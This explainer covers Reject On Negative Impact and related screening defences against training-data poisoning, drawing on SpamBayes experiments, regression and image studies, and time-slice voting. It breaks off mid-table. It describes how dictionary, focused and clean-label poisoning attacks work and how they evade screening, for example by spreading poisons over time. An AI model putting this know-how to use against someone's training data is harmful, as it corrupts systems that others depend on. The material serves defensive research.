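# Reject-on-negative-impact and validation-based screening of training data, and how poisoning attacks evade it

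## Training data that outsiders can supply

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) is a method for screening a machine-learning model's training data. Before adding a new example to the training set, the defender compares how well the model performs when trained with and without it, and rejects the example if it clearly makes the model worse. The method is a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants.

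Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed reject on negative impact (RONI) after finding ways to make the popular spam filter SpamBayes useless with little effort (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, 2008). The US standards agency NIST (2025) still lists RONI among the defences against poisoning, but misnames it "Region of Non-Interest". Later researchers applied the same test to other kinds of model, but the spam filter is still the easiest example for understanding what the attacker does and why the defence is designed as it is.

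### A filter that trains on incoming mail

A spam filter of this kind is a classifier, a program that assigns each input (here an email) one of a few labels. The user supplies a training set, which is a collection of labeled emails, and the training procedure derives the filter's rules from it by finding which features go with which label.

To measure how well the trained filter works, the user needs other emails with known labels that the filter has never trained on. These are held-out data, and the filter's accuracy is the share of them that it labels correctly. Testing on emails from the training set would overstate its accuracy, because the filter has already seen their labels. The SpamBayes developers tested every change to their program on held-out mail. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, their script divided a collection into several sets, trained on all but one, tested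 on the one left out, and repeated this until it had tested on every set. Held-out data used to make decisions about the training itself are usually called a validation set.

SpamBayes is a free, open-source spam filter that had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. Its users mark messages as spam or as "ham", the project's word for legitimate email, and the filter trains on those messages. SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) recommends training on recent mail, because people's interests and the look of spam change. Following this advice means regularly retraining on incoming mail, which anyone who knows the user's address can send.

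Nelson and colleagues started from the assumption that the attacker can control some of the victim's training data, which they called the contamination assumption. They considered an organisation that filters mail for many users and retrains its filter, say weekly, on everything those users receive. They restricted the attacker in two ways. The attacker can write any text in the body of an email but cannot freely choose its headers, which record details such as sender and route, and every attack email enters the training set labelled as spam.

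The attack works despite the second restriction because it doesn't depend on wrong labels. The attack emails are unsolicited mail from strangers, so a careful person can correctly mark each one as spam and the attack will still succeed. Retraining only on the filter's errors does not guarantee protection either, since an attacker may be able to write emails that the current filter gets wrong and that also do damage once it trains on them. Nelson and colleagues did not consider a user who looks through the training data and deletes whatever seems suspicious.

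They also noted that an attacker who could get emails into the training set as ham would be stronger still, because those emails could teach the filter to let spam through. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers trying this on Gmail by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is the defender's account, since Bursztein led anti-abuse research at Google. It shows that people outside research labs do try to manipulate other people's training sets, but not that they succeed.

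### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each email into tokens, which are mostly words, along with pieces of headers and web addresses. Each token gets a score between 0 (a sign of ham) and 1 (a sign of spam). The scoring rule comes from Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. For a token *w*, let *b(w)* be the share of spam emails in the training set that contain it, and *g(w)* the share of ham emails that do. The raw score is

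$$p(w) = \frac{b(w)}{b(w) + g(w)}$$

This is roughly the probability that an email containing *w* is spam if half of all email is spam. A word that has appeared in only one email, which was spam, would score exactly 1 on almost no evidence. Robinson corrects the scores of rare words by averaging the raw score with a neutral 0.5, which at the usual setting has the same weight as one email. The word then scores 0.75, and the correction shrinks as more emails containing it arrive.

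SpamBayes scores a whole message using up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores farthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines these scores into a single number from 0 to 1 using Fisher's method, a standard statistical technique for pooling separate pieces of evidence. At the default settings, a message scoring 0.15 or less is ham, one above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is "unsure". A message can score in the middle because it contains little evidence or strong evidence both ways. Robinson's example of the second case is a friend forwarding a piece of spam during a conversation about spam.

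The unsure label complicates any count of errors. If the mail program puts unsure messages in a separate folder, the user has to search that folder for real mail. If it leaves them in the inbox, the user sees more spam. Nelson and colleagues therefore considered a ham email marked unsure nearly as bad as one marked spam.

An attacker can shift the score of a rare word more easily than that of a common one, and names, product terms and slang are often rare. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails, and a certain surname occurs in ten of the ham emails and none of the spam. Its score is about 0.05. If an attacker gets 101 spam emails containing the surname into the training set, it appears in 2% of spam and 0.2% of ham, and its score rises to 0.90. If the same 101 emails also contain a common word that occurs in 20% of the ham and 2% of the spam, that word's score rises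 only from 0.09 to 0.16.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

The Berkeley attackers wanted legitimate email to score as spam. Putting a word into an attack email raises that word's score and barely changes the others, and a higher word score generally raises the score of any message containing that word. So the best attack email includes every word that the victim's future mail might contain. The number of words to include depends on what the attacker knows, and Nelson and colleagues derived two attacks from the two extremes of that knowledge.

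An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail except its language can send emails containing an entire dictionary. This dictionary attack is indiscriminate, meaning that it aims to make the model err on many inputs. Once enough legitimate mail has gone to the spam folder, the user switches the filter off and sees all the spam. One version used the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts, which did more harm because it included slang and common misspellings. With a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, 101 Usenet attack emails (1% of the training messages) were enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

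The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were enormous. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that at 2% contamination, the Usenet attack emails together contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set. When the paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008, Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, asked how big the messages would have to be. He also wrote that a very similar attack had been public for four years and that, as far as he had seen, spammers had not adopted it.

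The focused attack does not need such bulk. The attacker tries to block one particular email by filling spam with the words expected in it. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to stop a client from seeing a rival's bid, and so sends the client spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. The attacker can guess the words more easily if bids follow a common template. This is a targeted attack, meant to make the model err on one or a few chosen inputs while working normally on others.

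The experiment used 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the targets. The attack works despite the missed words because the score of a guessed word rises steeply, while the score of a missed word falls only a little as the number of spam emails without it grows.

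Two years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, ran both attacks on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 emails, half of them spam. Attack emails made up 1% of the training set. The table gives their results for a filter with no defence. The dictionary rows cover all legitimate mail in the test. The focused rows cover only the targeted emails and are averaged over 35 attacks.

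| Attack | Labelled ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Dictionary, Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Dictionary, Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Dictionary, every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | 0% | 21% | 79% |
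| Focused, 100% guessed | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The row for every possible token is a theoretical limit, since nobody could send such an email. The two real dictionaries still do serious damage, and a fairly well-informed focused attack harms its one target more than either dictionary harms the average email. The attacks make the filter worse only at recognising legitimate email. Under the Usenet attack it labelled 99% of spam correctly, up from 80% without the attack, because nearly all email had begun to look like spam, so a defender who tracked only the share of spam caught would have thought the filter was improving.

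Barreno and colleagues described attacks as lying on a spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate, and later researchers described attacks between the two extremes. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the subpopulation attack, which is meant to make the model err on one group of similar inputs, including members of the group that the attacker has never seen. A backdoor is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch added to a photograph. Jagielski and colleagues compared all these attacks by their damage to the target and their collateral damage, meaning errors on other inputs. An indiscriminate attack has almost no collateral damage because every input is a target, while in the other kinds the attacker tries to keep collateral damage low.

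"Availability" has two meanings in this literature. The Berkeley papers use "availability attack" for any attack that blocks legitimate input, including the focused attack. NIST and Jagielski et al. use "availability" for indiscriminate attacks, which degrade the model as a whole.

### Judging an email by its effect

Much of the work on cleaning training data tries to detect poisoned samples directly, relying on their being, in NIST's words, "typically different" from regular ones. A dictionary attack email with 90,000 distinct words fits that description. Mason suggested limiting how many tokens the filter trains on per message, which would blunt the attack, but the attacker can split the dictionary over many shorter emails. Nelson and colleagues expected that their attacks could be adjusted to evade checks on email size or word distribution. Rules about appearance do even less against the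 focused attack, which can use a sales pitch that mentions a few company names and differs from other spam only in its purpose.

Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring directly how much harm each email does. Their attacks work because training on the attack emails makes the filter misclassify other mail, and each attack email contributes to the damage. If the defender can measure that contribution by training with and without the email and comparing the errors on held-out mail, they can discard harmful emails without knowing what a poisoned email looks like. The same reasoning applies to any model that the defender can retrain and test, whatever the type of data.

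RONI assumes that the harm shows up in the held-out mail. A dictionary email raises the spam score of words that occur in almost every message, so nearly any sample of legitimate mail will show the damage. A focused email targets one future message, which the held-out mail may not resemble. In its first trial, RONI caught every dictionary email but could not tell the focused ones from ordinary spam.

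## How the reject-on-negative-impact test works

RONI tests each email, called the candidate point, by comparing two filters. The defender trains one on a small sample of existing mail, called the base training set, and the other on the same sample plus the candidate. The candidate's marginal impact is the difference between the two filters' performance on the validation set.

The Berkeley researchers published two versions of the test, which differ mainly in how the defender decides when the impact is bad enough to reject the candidate.

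### The 2008 version

Nelson and colleagues used a base training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, each half spam. Results from samples this small depend heavily on which messages they contain, so the researchers drew both sets at random five times from the mail collected for training and averaged the candidate's impact over the five draws.

A filter trained on only 20 messages is inaccurate, but one extra email changes it enough that the email's effect is easy to measure. With a base training set of ten ham and ten spam emails, Robinson's formula gives a score of 0.25 to a word that occurs in a tenth of the ham and none of the spam. Adding one spam email that contains the word raises its score to 0.48, which is inside the range that SpamBayes ignores, so the word no longer counts as evidence of ham. In an inbox of 500 ham and 500 spam emails, the same addition raises the score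 only from 0.01 to 0.03. If the word appears nowhere in the base training set, adding the spam email raises its score from a neutral 0.5 to 0.75, and a dictionary email does this to tens of thousands of words at once.

The small base set also makes the effect of a single attack email easier to detect. One dictionary email among 21 training messages makes up about 5% of the set, more than the 1% that was enough to ruin SpamBayes in the full-scale experiments. In an inbox of 10,000, it would be 0.01% of the messages, and its effect could easily get lost in ordinary variation. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), which used a test related to RONI, also reports that the training subsets had to be small enough for single points to have a significant impact.

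The 2008 trial compared 105 dictionary emails, 15 from each of seven versions of the attack, with 120 ordinary spam emails. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly labelled ham emails by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. No ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. The defender rejects any candidate whose negative impact exceeds a chosen threshold, and any threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 would have caught every attack email and kept all the ordinary spam. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack.

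The test separated the two groups completely, but the evidence was limited, and Nelson and colleagues called the experiments preliminary. They could place a threshold inside the gap between the groups after finding it, so the trial doesn't show how a defender should choose one for a different user's mail. A test that wrongly rejects 2% of non-attack spam would have about a 9% chance of screening 120 such emails without a mistake. They also tested only spam as candidates, so the results don't show how often RONI would reject legitimate email.

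The figure of 4.4 means that a single ordinary spam email could make the small filter fail on more than a sixth of the ham in the validation set. So the defender can't identify an attack from a large drop alone, without knowing how large a drop ordinary mail can cause.

Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence in the same paper, which keeps the attack emails and adjusts the filter's cut-offs instead. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam together, so cut-offs that move up with the scores might still separate the two. The defender trains on half of the mail, scores the other half, and picks new cut-offs from those scores. Under dictionary attacks, the adjusted filter never labelled ham as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it unsure. But it marked almost all spam unsure, even when attack emails made up just 1% of the inbox. Such a filter saves the user little work,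 and the Berkeley researchers later focused on RONI.

### The 2010 version

Barreno and colleagues replaced the hand-picked threshold with one that the defender computes from honest mail. The defender starts with an inbox *X* of messages already accepted for training and randomly sets some aside as the calibration set *C*. These messages are presumably clean, so their measured impacts show how much variation is normal. From the rest of *X*, the defender draws *k* pairs of sets, each with a base training set *Tᵢ* and a validation set *Vᵢ* (called a quiz set in the paper). The two sets in a pair share no messages, but different pairs may overlap.

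Let *TP(T, V)* be the number of spam emails in *V* that a filter trained on *T* labels correctly, and *TN(T, V)* the number of ham emails that it labels correctly. (The abbreviations stand for "true positives" and "true negatives", with spam as the positive class.) The impact of a candidate *z* is a pair of averages:

$$\Delta_{TP}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[TP(T_i \cup \{z\}, V_i) - TP(T_i, V_i)\right]$$

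$$\Delta_{TN}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[TN(T_i \cup \{z\}, V_i) - TN(T_i, V_i)\right]$$

The defender computes the same two numbers for every message *c* in the calibration set and places each threshold three standard deviations below the median:

$$\tau_{TP} = \underset{c \in C}{\mathrm{median}}\;\Delta_{TP}(c) - 3\,\underset{c \in C}{\mathrm{sd}}\;\Delta_{TP}(c)$$

$$\tau_{TN} = \underset{c \in C}{\mathrm{median}}\;\Delta_{TN}(c) - 3\,\underset{c \in C}{\mathrm{sd}}\;\Delta_{TN}(c)$$

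The defender rejects *z* if Δ_TP(*z*) < τ_TP or Δ_TN(*z*) < τ_TN. As pseudocode:

```
C = random part of X
draw k pairs (T[i], V[i]) from the rest of X

impact(z):
    for i = 1 to k:
        before = train(T[i])
        after  = train(T[i] + z)
        dTP[i] = TP(after, V[i]) - TP(before, V[i])
        dTN[i] = TN(after, V[i]) - TN(before, V[i])
    return mean(dTP), mean(dTN)

compute impact(c) for every c in C
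tau_TP = median(TP impacts in C) - 3 * sd(TP impacts in C)
tau_TN = median(TN impacts in C) - 3 * sd(TN impacts in C)

for each candidate z:
    (a, b) = impact(z)
    if a < tau_TP or b < tau_TN: reject z
    else: admit z
```

Counting ham and spam separately matters because a dictionary email makes the filter worse at recognising ham but better at catching spam, so overall accuracy understates the damage to legitimate mail. The full-scale Usenet attack cut the share of ham labelled correctly by 50 percentage points, but overall accuracy on an even mix of ham and spam fell by only 15.5 points, from 88.5% to 73%.

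The defender uses the calibration set to measure how much the effects of individual emails vary, and sets the threshold in standard deviations. If the base training sets are so small that every email has a large effect, the standard deviation grows and the threshold moves further out. The same rule can therefore work for different set sizes and different users, unlike a fixed limit such as "five lost ham emails".

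The test is also one-sided, because Barreno and colleagues reject a point only if it makes the results significantly worse. An email that changes the filter a great deal but improves its labelling passes the test. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) instead describes RONI as rejecting points that make the learned model "significantly different".

The defender tests every candidate in a batch against the same base training sets, so the order of testing doesn't matter. It can matter if the defender has to draw the base sets from the suspect data. In the procedure from *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, the defender starts with a threshold that only obviously harmful points fail, keeps the rejected points out of later base sets, and then lowers the threshold to find subtler ones. The paper recommends shuffling the data first.

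### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A defender has three pairs of training and validation sets, with 50 ham and 50 spam emails in each validation set. In the calibration set, the median change in correctly labelled ham is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the ham threshold is 0 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.8. For spam, the median is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the threshold is −2.4.

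Candidate A is a spam email with a long list of ordinary words, and candidate B is a normal advertisement. The table gives the number of validation emails labelled correctly before and after adding each one.

| Candidate and measure | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average change | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct ham | 46 → 39 | 47 → 42 | 45 → 37 | −6.7 | −1.8 |
| A, correct spam | 40 → 42 | 38 → 40 | 41 → 42 | +1.7 | −2.4 |
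| B, correct ham | 46 → 45 | 47 → 47 | 45 → 44 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| B, correct spam | 40 → 41 | 38 → 38 | 41 → 42 | +0.7 | −2.4 |

The defender rejects A because its ham average is far below the threshold. Failing on either measure is enough for rejection, so A's improvement on spam does not change the result.

The defender admits B, even though B also made the filter slightly worse at recognising ham, because non-attack emails often do the same and a drop of 0.7 is within their normal range. Admission therefore shows only that an email did no unusual harm to the filter's performance on these validation sets, not that it is harmless.

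### Results on dictionary attacks

Barreno and colleagues took their mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a research collection of 92,189 emails based on the mail of the energy company Enron. They used 25 ham and 25 spam emails from each inbox of about 1,000 messages for calibration, then drew three pairs of training and validation sets from the remaining 950, with 100 messages in each set. One candidate added to a base training set of 100 makes up about 1% of the training messages, the same share that the attack emails had in the full inbox.

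They kept another test set of about 50 messages separate to measure the finished filter's accuracy. They rotated the test set through the mail in 20 rounds and ran RONI five times in each round, for 100 runs in total. The separate test set is important because RONI picks training data that do well on the validation sets, so the filter's accuracy on those sets would look better than it really is.

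RONI rejected every dictionary email, whether the attacker had used the Aspell dictionary, the Usenet word list or the theoretical list of every possible token. Each one changed the error rates by more than five standard deviations from the calibration median, and the threshold was three. The table compares the finished filters with and without screening. It shows only the Usenet attack because the results after screening were the same for all three.

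| Training mail | Ham labelled ham | Ham unsure | Ham labelled spam | Spam labelled spam | Spam unsure | Spam labelled ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no RONI | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% | 18% | 2.6% |
| No attack, RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 87% | 11% | 2.0% |
| Usenet attack, no RONI | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Usenet attack, RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 87% | 11% | 2.0% |

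The two rows with RONI are identical because RONI removed every attack email. The only remaining effect comes from the non-attack emails that RONI rejected by mistake.

RONI works well against indiscriminate attacks because their damage shows up in almost any sample of the user's mail. An attack that makes the filter fail on one ham email in ten should cause about five failures in a validation set with 50 ham emails, which is easy to notice when a non-attack email usually causes one or none. An attack that damaged less mail would be harder to detect but also less indiscriminate. Focused attacks mostly got past the 2010 version as well.

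The argument also depends on each attack email doing visible harm by itself, since RONI tests emails one at a time. A dictionary email does such harm because it contains the full word list.

### The cost on clean mail

Barreno and colleagues also ran RONI on 1,000 ordinary, attack-free messages. It rejected 2.8% of the ham and 3.1% of the spam. If the impacts of attack-free emails followed a bell curve, about 0.1% of them would fall below each three-standard-deviation threshold, or at most 0.3% below one or the other. The real rate was about ten times that maximum. A likely reason is that most emails change hardly any labels, which keeps the standard deviation small, while a few unusual ones have a much larger effect.

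The researchers expected the loss of useful training mail to make the filter less accurate. The share of ham labelled correctly did fall, from 97% to 95%, but the share of spam labelled correctly rose from 80% to 87%. Their explanation is that some honest emails confuse the filter more than they help it, perhaps because they happen to share some characteristics with attack emails.

That may be right, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that all scores moved a little towards spam. After screening, the filter marked more ham as unsure or spam, and less spam as ham or unsure. Some of the improvement on spam may therefore come from the filter being stricter rather than better. Users who care most about losing legitimate email would not welcome this tradeoff, although the filter's overall accuracy on an even mix of ham and spam rose from 88.5% to 91%.

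The dictionary emails' margin was wide enough that a threshold of five standard deviations would still have caught all of them. It would have rejected no more honest mail than the threshold of three, and probably less, but it would have given weaker protection against attacks with a smaller effect per email. Barreno and colleagues did not report results for other thresholds.

They left open whether RONI is worth using in practice, since that depends on the risk of attack and on the defender's resources (screening made training about a hundred times slower in their experiments). Their figures allow a rough estimate, for legitimate mail (ham) alone, of how common attacks must be for RONI to help. RONI lowers the share of ham labelled correctly by 2 percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by 48 points under the Usenet attack, so it improves average accuracy on ham if such attacks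 affect more than about 4% of retrainings. For the weaker Aspell attack, the threshold is about 6.5%.

It is hard to tell whether real attacks are that common. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), reproduces four suspicious emails that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010. They consist largely of disconnected words, and three contain many rare words that a filter trained on these emails would probably learn to treat as signs of spam. But Nelson did not see enough such messages to poison a large commercial filter.

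Nelson's thesis has the same algorithm, settings and results as the 2010 paper, but he adds that an insider, someone with privileged access to the system, could bypass RONI entirely. He also notes that an early form of RONI appeared in the 2008 master's thesis of Udam Saini, a co-author of the original spam paper.

### Honest mail of a new kind

Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI could slow the filter's learning. When a user correctly marks a new type of spam, the message may look very different from earlier spam and more like some of the user's legitimate email, so RONI may reject it.

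Suppose spammers start sending fake project updates that read like the user's work email. Training on one of them as spam raises the scores of words such as "meeting" and "deadline", so the filter marks some of the ham in the validation set as unsure. It also makes the filter better at catching the next fake update. But the fake updates are new, so the validation set contains none of them, and the defender measures the harm to ham classification without measuring the improvement in catching spam.

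The test can also reject new kinds of legitimate email. A user buying a house may start to get honest messages from mortgage lenders, full of words that previously appeared only in spam in the filter's training data. Marking these messages as ham lowers the scores of those words, so the filter misses some of the mortgage spam in the validation set. The count of correctly labelled spam falls below its threshold, and the defender discards a message that the user wanted the filter to learn from.

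One such mistake can also lead to another. In the 2010 design, the defender does not add rejected messages to the inbox from which it draws the comparison sets. When the next fake project update arrives, the inbox still contains nothing like it, so the defender is likely to reject it for the same reason. The filter can learn about the new kind of spam only from examples mild enough to pass or examples that somebody adds by hand.

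Barreno and colleagues wrote that this effect is hard to quantify and may or may not matter in practice. Their rejection rates of 2.8% and 3.1% don't settle the question, because the inbox and the 1,000 candidates came from the same collection, so the candidates would have included few kinds of mail that the inbox lacked. It would be more informative to sort the mail by date, build the inbox from the earlier messages and screen the later ones. Wrong rejections would probably be more common in that test, because people's mail changes over time. SpamBayes users retrain for the same reason, so RONI may be most likely to reject the messages that make retraining useful.

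The problem extends beyond spam. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* treats RONI as one of several defences that rely on a trusted set, data the defender assumes is free of poison. In 2018 the paper still listed as an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also causing the defender to reject clean points unlike those in the set. Adding recent emails to the validation set would let the defender count the benefits of new examples, but recent email is also the easiest for an attacker to supply.

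## Where the trusted comparison data come from

RONI measures how a candidate point changes a small model's performance on a small validation set, so its results are only as reliable as the data used to train and validate that model. If an attacker has already poisoned that data, the defender may admit poisons and reject honest data. To get clean comparison data, a defender can check examples by hand, draw them at random and hope that poisons are rare, or use the times when the data arrived.

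### Checking examples by hand

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* describes a dilemma for defenders who rely on a trusted set. Trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, but a defender who can collect a lot of it can train on it alone and doesn't need to screen other data. A trusted set therefore helps with screening only if it is large enough to judge other data by and too small to train a good model on.

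For some attacks such a size clearly exists. The 2008 version of RONI caught every dictionary email using only 20 training and 50 validation messages per draw, far too few to train a useful filter. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives an even clearer case from image recognition. It assigned wrong labels to 20% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A model trained on everything reached 70% accuracy. MW-Net, a method that uses a small clean set to decide how much weight each training image should get, reached 91% with only 100 clean images, or ten per class, which are too few to train such an accurate classifier on their own.

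The defender needs less data to judge the model than to train it because the damage here is widespread. A drop in average performance is enough to reveal the damage, so the data used for judging don't have to cover every kind of input the model must learn.

The advantage disappears when an attack damages only a rare kind of input, because the validation set then has to contain that kind. If a group of emails makes up 0.1% of a user's mail, the defender needs about 3,000 randomly chosen emails for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In the 2010 experiments, an inbox of about 1,000 messages was enough to train a filter that recognised 97% of legitimate mail. Against such narrow attacks, a defender who can check 3,000 emails by hand might as well train on them.

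Even a defender who trains only on trusted data has to keep checking new examples if the data keep changing, or the model will learn only what was common when the checking stopped.

### Drawing a random sample

It takes less work to draw the comparison data from the suspect data, as the Berkeley researchers did in 2008. If poisons are rare, a small sample may contain none. With 1% of messages poisoned, the 70 messages in one draw of the 2008 test would all be clean about half the time. For the 200 messages in one pair of sets in the 2010 version, the chance is about 13%. With 20% poisoned, the chance that even 50 points would all be clean is about one in 70,000.

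The effect of a stray poison email depends on which set it lands in. If it lands in the base training set, it hides the effect of the next one. In the earlier example, one added spam email raised a word's score from 0.25 to 0.48, which SpamBayes ignores. If that email is already in the base set, a second one raises the score only to 0.59, which SpamBayes also ignores, so the second email does no harm through this word.

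Poisons in the calibration set make large drops in performance look normal. In the invented example of candidate A, the ham threshold was −1.8. Suppose one of the 50 calibration messages is an attack email like A. The standard deviation then rises from 0.6 to about 1.1, and the threshold falls to about −3.4. With six such emails, it falls to about −6.8, and the defender accepts A, even though training on A makes the filter classify 6.7 fewer ham emails correctly.

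A mislabelled poison in the validation set is even worse, because the defender gives the model a higher score for predicting the attacker's label. Dictionary emails cause little trouble of this kind because their spam labels are correct and the 2010 version counts ham separately. An attacker who controls labels, or the numbers a model learns to predict, can do much more harm.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) tried RONI in such a setting in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. They used linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices. The attacker tried to raise the model's mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted and true values) by adding poisoned examples amounting to between 4% and 20% of the training data, and chose both the inputs and the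 number attached to them.

The researchers followed the 2008 paper in using 50 validation points and averaging over five trials, and they noted that the validation set might itself contain outliers. They considered five sizes for the base training set, from 25 points up to the number of clean points. RONI did not protect the models consistently, and in some cases it did worse than no defence. Under their strongest optimisation attack, it increased the error of ridge regression, a variant that penalises large weights, by 18.11% over the undefended model. They don't state the poisoning rate, and the dataset is probably house prices, which they discuss just before. On that dataset, the attack alone had multiplied the error of ridge regression by about 60, so RONI would have failed to undo the damage and made it slightly worse.

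Jagielski and colleagues attribute RONI's failure against their attack to the small effect of each poisoned point. They say RONI can identify only outliers with a high impact, while their attack produces points that resemble the rest of the training data. They regard RONI's success against dictionary emails as a special case.

That explains why RONI admitted the poisons, but for the error to go up, the screening must also have removed clean points that the model needed. Contaminated validation data could cause this, especially when errors are squared. Suppose a model misses 48 clean validation points by 0.05 each and two poisons by 0.5 each. The squared errors total 0.12 for the clean points and 0.5 for the poisons, so the two poisons account for about 80% of the measured error. A clean candidate that pulls the model away from the poisons now looks harmful, and another poison looks helpful.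 The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from contaminated validation data and how much from the weak effect of each poison.

A larger random sample would not solve the problem, because on average it would contain the same share of poisoned points. The same study's defence, TRIM, uses no trusted set. It fits the model repeatedly, leaving out the worst-fitting points each time, and kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's.

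### Letting different periods vote

People who monitor computer networks have a similar problem, but their data have no labels. An anomaly sensor is a program that learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat that attack as normal. *Casting out Demons*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, appeared in the same year as the first RONI paper and proposed a five-step procedure for cleaning the traffic, using the time at which each packet (a small unit of network data) arrived.

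1. Divide the training traffic into time slices. For about 500 hours of traffic, slices of three to five hours worked well, which gives roughly 100 to 170 slices.
2. Train a separate sensor, called a micro-model, on each slice.
3. Test every packet with every micro-model. The vote *Lᵢ* of micro-model *i* is 0 if the packet looks normal to it and 1 if it looks abnormal.
4. Combine the votes into a score between 0 and 1, giving each micro-model a weight *wᵢ*. The weights can all be equal, or each can be the number of packets in the slice:

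$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

5. Train the final sensor on the packets whose score is no higher than a threshold *V*. Use the other packets to train a second model, which represents abnormal traffic.

Nobody has to know which slices are clean. If an attack occurs in only a few slices, the micro-models from those slices accept it, and all the others vote against it. With equal weights, an attack present in a share *Nₚ* of the slices gets a score of about 1 − *Nₚ*, so the defender removes it only if

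$$1 - N_p > V$$

For example, a defender might use 100 slices of five hours each and a threshold of 0.5. A worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) active for 20 hours appears in four or five slices. Its packets score at least 0.95, so the defender removes them. A 300-hour attack appears in 60 slices and its packets score 0.40, so they stay in the training data and the final sensor learns to ignore them.

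Cretu and colleagues reported that this cleaning raised the average detection rate fivefold. They expected most attacks to be brief, because administrators patch or disconnect infected machines soon after an outbreak. They acknowledged that this assumption may fail while a fast worm spreads or attackers flood a network with traffic, and that it does fail for persistent attacks.

They countered persistent attacks by having several sites share their models of abnormal traffic. If a packet looks normal at one site but matches another site's abnormal model, the first site inspects it or sends it to a closely monitored copy of the server to see whether it does damage. An attacker would then have to disguise the attack as normal traffic at every participating site. Sharing models helps only if some other site has recognised the attack as abnormal.

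An attacker can also choose when to send the poisoned data. The spammer who needs 101 dictionary emails can send two a week for a year. The attack takes longer to work, but every monthly slice contains about eight of the emails.

Voting also removes anything absent from most periods, including legitimate data, a drawback that RONI shares. Cretu and colleagues partly intended this, since the random parts of web cookies, for example, are no use to a sensor. In other applications, however, the rare examples may be the important ones.

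*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* tested micro-models against a targeted attack with correctly labelled poisons. On the task of predicting which organisations would suffer a data breach, the attack succeeded 34% of the time without a defence. Micro-models fixed 55% of the attacks, which would leave about 15% of attempts successful, but the model's performance fell from 98% to 91% of the clean model's. On a second task, predicting whether a software vulnerability has a working exploit, micro-models fixed none of the attacks, and performance fell to a third of the clean model's. The paper gives no micro-model result for its malware detector.

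The loss on the exploit task may come from removing rare examples. Attackers exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities, so many time slices would contain few such cases, and the vote could discard them as abnormal. The defence did far more damage on this task than the attack, which had succeeded only 6% of the time and had not measurably reduced overall performance.

### When the trusted set contains poisons

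Checking data by hand produces a clean set only if the checker can recognise poisoned examples. This is often impossible with clean-label poisons, because the attacker changes only the input, usually slightly, and the label still looks correct even to an expert.

Zeng and colleagues measured how well people spot poisoned images. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack, and recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Three inspectors examined each set, and nobody saw more than one set. Inspectors missed 8% of the poisons when the attack changed only labels, about 11% when it changed both images and labels, and more than 86% when it changed only images. That last result is hardly better than flagging a tenth of the images at random, which would miss 90%. Inspectors also wrongly flagged about 9%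 of the clean images.

At those rates, checking would barely help against attacks that change only the images, lowering the poisoned share of the data from 10% to about 9.5%. For attacks that change both, the share would fall to about 1.3%.

To test whether a remainder of that size matters, the researchers added poisoned examples to the small clean set that each of five defences needs. The first three columns of figures give the results with a clean set, with a contaminated set, and with either no defence or pure guessing.

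| Defence and measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | No defence or guessing | Poisons in the set |
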